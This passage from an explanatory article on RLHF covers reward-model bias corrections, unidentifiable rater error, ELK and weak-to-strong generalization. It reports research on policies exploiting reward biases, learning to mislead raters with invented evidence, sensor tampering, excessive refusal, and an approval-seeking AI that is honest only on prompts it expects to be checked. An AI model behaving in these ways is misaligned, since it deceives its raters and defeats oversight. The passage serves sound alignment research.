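To classify a correction, the researchers compare a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether the average level of any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
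| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

"No effect" allows for shorter answers, as long as their quality and their other spurious features stay the same.

This definition of substitution is broad. It includes changes in either direction, so a policy that became less overconfident would count too. It also doesn't require the reward model to favour the other feature, so it covers some side effects as well as cases where a policy exploits a second bias. For example, confidence could rise simply because shorter answers have less room for hedging.

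### Why test scores can't separate them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed test set can distinguish between four outcomes of a correction: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. The proof keeps the test set, the reward model and the correction fixed, so every test score stays the same, and shows that changing only the starting policy can produce all four outcomes.

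A small example with two spurious features works the same way. Suppose an answer earns one point for being long, one for sounding confident and one for being correct, and users care only about correctness. The correction removes the point for length. There are five starting policies. In each, half the answers are long, half are confident and half are correct, but the policies combine these traits differently. Where confidence depends on length, 30% of long answers and 70% of short ones are confident. Where correctness depends on length, either 40% of long answers and 60% of short ones are correct, or the reverse. Among answers of the same length, confidence and correctness are unrelated.

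The table shows the results of ideal training at β = 1, first with the original reward and then with the corrected one.

| Long answers compared with short ones | Confident answers | Correct answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less often correct | 73.1% → 73.1% | 69.3% → 73.1% | Success |
| Less often correct, less confident | 66.6% → 74.5% | 70.7% → 74.5% | Success with a side effect |
| More often correct, less confident | 63.8% → 71.6% | 75.4% → 71.6% | Substitution |
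| More often correct | 73.1% → 73.1% | 76.6% → 73.1% | Overcorrection |
| No difference | 73.1% → 73.1% | 73.1% → 73.1% | No effect |

In the substitution case, a long, hedged, correct answer scores 2 under the original reward, and a short, confident, wrong answer scores 1. After the correction, both score 1, even though the reward model treats confidence the same way as before.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also relies on a test set that differs from the starting policy's own answers. If the test answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by exp(score / β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

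Reward models' test scores still partly predict training results. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning. Accuracy can therefore help identify poor reward models to discard, but models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

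A second theorem shows that it is enough for the developer to also measure true quality and every other spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. Making the measurements is hard in practice because the developer needs an independent standard of quality and a complete list of spurious features.

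Ranking tests also miss changes in scale. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction usually changes how widely the scores spread, so a policy may look less biased afterwards only because training changed it less.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps of GRPO. The reward was the score from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

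The trained policies then answered 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Another language model graded the answers. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In a test of sycophancy, a user challenged their answers, and the researchers counted how often a policy changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

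| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers that became wrong after a challenge | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

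With the penalty at λ = 8, the policies wrote shorter answers, claimed more confidence and got far more trivia questions wrong. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Policies trained without a penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes. Neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed significantly. At λ = 4, confidence and accuracy moved in the same directions as at λ = 8, but the changes were too small to be clear with four seeds.

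The researchers classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already favour confident answers, as Fein and colleagues found. However, they did not test whether this reward model favoured confident answers among those the trained policies wrote.

The evidence for a loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a shift towards confidence. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43. Falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and rising confidence for 0.04. A preference for confident wording doesn't by itself explain why a policy would get more trivia questions wrong, so the penalty may have damaged free-form answers in some other way. The size of the loss of accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29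 to 0.52.

There was little length bias to correct. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps because the researchers capped training answers at 256 tokens. The stronger penalty left the average 22 tokens below its starting point. The researchers chose the penalties in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, so a weaker or better-fitted penalty might have done less harm. They used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and they did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions.

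Independent replications are hard to find, but two other studies make the result more plausible. Wang and colleagues tested the same reward model on 17 traits that might mislead it. It favoured ten that a stronger language model judged to make answers worse. These included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials, so a policy has plenty of other biases to exploit in this reward model. Miao and colleagues trained three larger models with a length penalty, and the answers still got worse late in training. The remaining fault was excessive refusal, which is closer to the opposite of overconfidence. They gave examples of this but did not measure whether policies trained without the penalty refused less.

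### Retesting two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two length corrections that work on already trained reward models. Huang and colleagues' local regression subtracts the score expected from an answer's length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the reward model's activations.

A 1-billion-parameter language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each chose the best answer with and without a correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers fitted each correction on some prompts and tested it on others.

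On AlpacaEval, local regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all the prompts. But within prompts, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. As with ODIN, the pooled correlation can be close to zero even if, for each prompt, the reward model still scores longer or shorter answers higher.

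The table shows the correlations within AlpacaEval prompts. It also shows how often a judge preferred the answer chosen with the corrected reward to the one chosen with the original reward, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, local regression | Correlation, activation removal | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, activation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
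| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Local regression turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. It significantly improved the choices of two reward models and worsened those of two others, though by less than two percentage points each time. Activation removal brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the choices of four reward models. But its result for the AllenAI model, which had already preferred shorter answers, was the worst in the table.

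On the mathematics problems, local regression left all five reward models preferring longer answers. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because of a 3.6-point drop for the AllenAI model. Activation removal raised the average to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

The comparison between the two methods needs some caution, partly because three of the researchers, including Fein and Lamparth, had helped develop activation removal. The researchers derived that method's direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which suits a test of preferences within prompts. They fitted local regression to the pooled answers and ran it at its default strength, without tuning it for each reward model. None of this undermines the finding that a correlation near zero in pooled answers can hide a preference within prompts.

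The researchers measured only one spurious feature, length, so these retests don't show that one bias replaced another. Where choices got worse, the cause could be overcorrection or a different bias taking over. Best-of-N with 64 candidates only roughly approximates training a policy.

### The link between length and sycophancy

Substitution is more likely when spurious features tend to occur together. To measure one such link, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. A language-model judge labelled 38.7% of the responses as endorsing the poster's behaviour.

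Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for differences between models and between posts (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This may be because disagreement takes more explanation. A length penalty could then favour flattery by penalising disagreement more heavily.

The evidence linking shorter responses to sycophancy depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models also gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on the posters, and models that sided with the poster did not write reliably shorter responses. The data are observational, so they can't show that shortening a response makes it more sycophantic. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

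Correcting one bias may also reduce another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also made the other worse. In that setting, a length penalty might reduce sycophancy too. Developers therefore can't assume that correcting one bias will affect another in the same direction across models or tasks.

### What published tests leave out

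Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to certify a success by their definition.

In five of the works, true quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, are included because of the best-of-N retests. Another twelve works measured optimised policies' answers and reported an improvement, but reported too little about other spurious features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether the policy's answers had improved. No work measured confidence in the policy's answers, although a length correction seems likely to change it.

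The survey shows how little anyone knows about the side effects of these methods, including methods that improved a policy's overall results. It doesn't show that 30 corrections failed, because a correction can work even if its developers didn't collect the evidence to certify it. The researchers also set the standard of evidence themselves.

Correcting several biases together might reduce the risk that fixing one makes another worse. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida say in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that corrections aimed only at length tend to involve trade-offs in performance. They instead find neurons in the reward model whose activity closely follows any of several known biases, and suppress those signals when the model scores an answer. This leaves fewer known biases for a policy to exploit. The policy's answers still need testing, because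 a joint correction can also work on a fixed test set but fail in training, and a policy may exploit a bias that nobody listed.

### Checks for a new correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks for developers who claim to have corrected a bias:

1. Use the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting answers with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
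2. Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers. List every feature tested, and claim only that no substitution occurred among them.
3. Measure correlations among answers to the same prompt as well as across the whole test set.
4. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, to reveal any change in scale.
5. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
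6. Fit the correction on at least two test sets, such as one that people judged and one that a language model judged, and compare the outcomes.

If quality falls, they also recommend trying partial corrections. If half the correction improves on the original reward, for example, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction does, the correction is removing something useful along with the bias. That happens in the overcorrection case from the small example, where long answers are more often correct. Removing half of the point for length leaves 75.0% of answers correct, compared with 73.1% after the full correction and 76.6% with no correction.

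## Which rater errors can no correction remove?

Developers can't tell a successful correction from an overcorrection without a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters' choices, because those choices reflect both quality and bias. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores A 1 point higher. A may be 1 point better, with no bias involved, or it may be 1 point worse but have a trait, such as flattery, that raters overvalue by 2 points. Any combination of quality difference and bias that adds up to 1 point predicts the same 73%, so collecting more comparisons would not show which combination is correct.

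### What choices alone can reveal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a more general version of this problem: whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, when people may be irrational in unknown ways. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

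"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. A rater who always chooses flattering answers could therefore want flattery, honesty or nothing at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices also fails, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be: the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, the person wants exactly what they do, or the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Any sensible explanation, such as "raters like accurate answers and usually recognise them", also has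 an opposite of similar length, "raters like inaccurate answers and usually fail to choose them".

These results depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. The claim that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human bias is complicated. But the mirror image alone shows that choosing the simplest explanation can't establish whether a rater likes or dislikes accuracy.

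Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Even a modest assumption can be enough to identify a bias. If a developer assumes that an answer's position on the screen does not affect its quality, any effect of position on raters' choices is bias. Local regression relies on a stronger assumption, that quality is on average unrelated to length.

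An independent standard can also break the tie. Suppose a fact-checker has confirmed that the two answers in each pair in a set are equally good, except that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering answer 88% of the time. The bias towards flattery is then about 2 points. If A flatters the user and B doesn't, subtracting this bias turns A's 1-point lead in the original comparison into a 1-point deficit. This assumes that flattery sways raters as much in the original comparison as in the checked pairs.

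### Biases nobody has named

A developer with an independent standard for which answer is better can detect rater errors without knowing their cause. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers with known verdicts and get 150 wrong. Of the answers they wrongly chose, 60% quote an official, compared with 20% of the answers they chose correctly in the other 850 pairs. The difference suggests a bias toward answers that quote officials, which nobody had thought to look for. A developer who checks hundreds of traits will find some differences by chance, so the suspected bias needs a second test on new pairs.

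Training a policy can also expose a bias no one has identified by exaggerating it. A small preference that is hard to see in the ratings may become obvious once most of the policy's answers cater to it. But people still have to recognise the result as a fault, and the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

We can know that a bias exists without knowing how much to subtract for it. In an anchoring experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the bias would have to explain this difference and predict the size of the effect for each person. A correction that subtracted the average effect would be too strong in some cases and too weak in others.

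Unnamed biases can therefore be corrected wherever someone can check enough answers, but not if they affect only questions that nobody can check.

### Errors all raters share

Comparing raters' scores with each other doesn't reveal an error the raters share, whether the scores agree or differ. Suppose two raters score an answer 7 and 8. If the answer deserves a 5, both scores are too high and the first rater is closer. The scores would still differ by 1 point if the answer deserved a 10, but then both would be too low and the second rater would be closer.

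*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that learn from several imperfect sources of labels, which can be people or other models. Disagreements between sources show how each source's error differs from the average error, but not what the average is. In one of the paper's examples, two situations produce the same labels, but the best weights for the two sources are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. No method that uses only the labels can choose the best weights in both situations.

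A few correct labels can be enough to determine which sources should get more weight. With five sources, a developer has at most four unknowns to estimate, however large the model trained on their labels. The proofs cover numerical labels and learners whose predictions are a linear function of those labels, so they are only a rough guide to neural reward models. Better weights can't cancel an error that every source makes to the same degree, because any weighted average of the labels contains that error in full.

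Using different AI models as judges doesn't guarantee different errors. To stop a policy from exploiting its own judgements of its solutions, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) added three judges from other model families and rewarded the policy according to the average log-probability that all four judges gave to "Yes". The policy still found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

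A developer can correct an error that raters share by using an independent standard, such as a calculation or an experiment, or a group of raters who don't make the error because their training was different. In Cotra's example of an AI trained by the medieval Church, the correction would have to come from astronomical observations, because other clergy would make the same mistake.

### Claims raters cannot verify

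Sometimes a correct answer exists but raters don't have the time, documents or knowledge to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what RLHF does in this situation. In a reading task, a policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a difficult problem.

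The researchers trained the reading policy with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. The 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

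| Task and training reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

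Training made the answers more convincing but hardly more correct. Raters worked at least as hard on the trained policy's answers as on the earlier ones. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The policy learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. One of its programs passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

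These results suggest that rater error can change during training, which is a problem for any correction based on earlier measurements. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct both before and after training, and raters always approve 80% of the correct ones. If they approve 41.0% of the wrong answers before training, they approve 60.5% of all answers. If they approve 65.1% of the wrong answers after training, they approve 72.6% of all answers. A developer who assumed the earlier error rate would conclude that 81% of the answers were now correct, when the true share is still 50%. To avoid this, developers have to measure rater error again on the trained policy's answers.

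A later replication casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code for the reading task. During training, the policy saw only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. Neither the policy nor the reward models could reliably tell which answer was correct, so persuasion was almost the only way to get more reward.

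Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

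The replication did not include the tests with human raters, the experiment with the other reward model or the programming experiment. However, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but consider the original effects much too large to be typical. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long document either.

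Both results support giving reward models the evidence they need to recognise a correct answer. The replication indicates that training can then greatly improve accuracy. The original experiment gives reason for caution when no one can supply that evidence, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

More time, quotations from the source and critiques can help raters verify claims they otherwise couldn't, and some predictions can be checked once the outcome is known. When raters still can't verify a claim, a developer can let them record "can't tell" and exclude those comparisons from training. This keeps guesses out of the preference data, but the reward model will still score such answers.

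### Questions with no agreed right answer

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because they lack information. Suppose 60% of raters want blunt criticism of their writing, 40% want gentle criticism, and none of them makes a mistake when rating. The Bradley-Terry model scores blunt criticism 0.41 points higher. If a policy starts by giving each kind equally often, ideal training at β = 0.1 makes 98% of its criticism blunt, even though 40% of raters prefer gentle criticism.

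A developer can't correct this without deciding whether the policy should follow the majority, match the 60:40 split or ask each user. The ratings are compatible with all three, so the developer has to decide whose preferences count and when.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can even change how people judge their own values. So if a developer asks raters to identify their own biases, the answers will depend partly on how and when the question is asked.

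Parts of questions about values can still have right answers. For example, raters may disagree about how blunt criticism should be but agree that it should not invent flaws. Developers can correct raters' factual errors and effects that raters themselves reject, such as a preference for whichever response appears first. The remaining choice is between values, and more accurate raters would not remove it.

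### What is true and what a human would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine a harder version of the verification problem, in which the AI has information that its raters can't see. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. The model would have information about the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the footage, but people who saw only the footage would approve. The problem is to train the model to report the information it has.

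Suppose a model monitors a warehouse through a camera, and a developer trains a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions about the stock. People can supply correct answers as long as the camera works. The reporter could learn to answer from all the information the model has about the warehouse, which researchers call direct translation. It could also learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage, which researchers call human simulation. If a thief covers the lens with a photograph of full shelves and takes the stock, a direct translator reports that the stock is gone, while a human simulator reports that it is safe.

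Suppose training contains 1,000 questions about a working camera and people answer all of them correctly. Both reporters score 1,000 points. If a thief instead fools the people on 10 of the questions and the developer records their mistaken answers, the human simulator still scores 1,000 and the direct translator scores 990. The developer could correct those 10 answers only if they knew about the thefts. They could stage some thefts to know the right answers, but the training data would still lack thefts too sophisticated for anyone to stage or detect.

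The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to favor honest reporters over human simulators by rewarding answers that vary with the model's internal state. A human simulator's answers would vary less because it ignores information that isn't visible in the footage. The results also give a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without becoming more truthful. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the model's knowledge, this strategy is also simpler than answering honestly.

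The counterexample shows that the proposal isn't guaranteed to work. It doesn't show which kind of reporter ordinary training would produce, and that depends on which one is easier to learn.

### Would error-free ratings favour a caring AI?

The same tie arises between an AI that cares about what raters value and one that seeks their approval. In the earlier example, raters' mistakes put the first AI 50 points behind. Error-free ratings would only make their scores equal.

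The policy formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the two systems are two answers that are equally likely before training, and β is 10 points of total score. A 50-point deficit lowers the caring system's probability from 50% to 0.7%, a 10-point deficit lowers it to 27%, and no deficit leaves it at 50%. If it started at 10%, error-free ratings would leave it at 10%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real training gradually adjusts one policy rather than choosing between two finished systems. But they show that a partial correction can remove most of the pressure against care, though even a perfect one creates no pressure towards it.

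Adding checked answers can give the caring system an advantage over an AI that predicts what raters would choose, but not over one that predicts what score the developer will finally record. Suppose a developer finds 20 prompts on which raters are fooled and replaces their choices with verified ones. The first AI now loses up to 20 points, while the second loses none. The second AI also aims for approval, but from the whole process of rating and checking. If it can tell which prompts the developer is likely to check, it can be honest on those and flatter the raters on the rest.

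Wen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to using error-free ratings. They rewarded policies only for making the right choice in the reading task or writing code that passed every test. Correctness improved, and wrong answers misled raters much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. But in the reading task, the policy's explanations were generally unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure", because the reward had not covered explanations. The experiment supports correcting the reward to reduce deception. It measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether either policy cared about being right.

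When care and approval-seeking earn the same reward, something other than the ratings must determine which one the model learns. One candidate is the starting policy, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing and may already tend towards honest help. Another is how simple each is to learn. Approval-seeking could be harder because it requires working out what raters will believe as well as what is true. But where the truth is complicated and human opinion is simple, predicting opinion could be easier.

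### Can a model outgrow its raters' errors?

A more optimistic view is that capable models don't need perfect ratings, because they can learn the intended task from imperfect examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small language models in place of human raters. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to find the best performance it could reach. They then calculated

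share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

If a weak model scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and a model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied every one of the weak model's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of it.

Across 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded confident predictions, which encouraged it to keep its own answer when it disagreed with a label. Burns and colleagues think GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

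The same approach worked poorly for reward models. This was the study's weakest result, and the one closest to correcting rater bias. Students trained to predict preferences for ChatGPT's answers performed far below the level they could reach with better labels, and the researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Later theory explains why the results vary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises work that attributes the improvement to mistakes the strong model cannot fit. Li and Cai similarly conclude that the student does better when most of the weak sources' error lies outside the patterns it can represent. In one of their examples, the sources have the same average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student reproduces errors that are easy to represent,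 and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) likewise warns that a strong model can learn to imitate mistakes that are easy to learn.

Raters' liking for long or flattering answers is an easy pattern for a model to imitate. Random slips and muddled reasoning are harder to imitate, so a strong model may filter them out and keep the systematic errors.

Optimists can reply that newer methods help a strong model judge which weak models to trust. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned how much weight to give each of several weak ones, and it usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which that was. Li and Cai's proof means that no such method can always succeed without correct labels, but it may work in the cases that matter if the strong model's own knowledge tends to favour the better weak model.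 *Trust Functions* (2026) also trains a strong model to decide when to trust a weak one, but it cites evidence that confident but wrong labels can badly disrupt learning when new questions differ from earlier ones.

Critics can answer that a policy in reinforcement learning tries many answers and repeats whatever earns reward, so it can find errors that a student given flawed labels would rarely encounter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested how the pattern of errors affects this search. For each of 64 prompts, an automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The more prompts shared it, the more the policy exploited it, at every learning rate where training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, because nothing learned on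 one prompt could carry over to another.

That result fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on regular, easily described errors. But exploitation rose or fell during training depending on the learning rate, so a shared error doesn't make growing exploitation inevitable. The optimists can also point out that a policy can't exploit a mistake it never finds, and that developers can stop training early or keep the policy close to its starting point.

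Burns and colleagues note that their analogy is limited because their strong models may have had little reason to learn how small language models make mistakes, so those mistakes may have been unusually hard to copy. Future models will probably know a great deal about how people think, which would make human errors easier to copy. A closer test would use a capable model that already knows both the truth and what people with a known misconception believe, and train it on those people's ratings.
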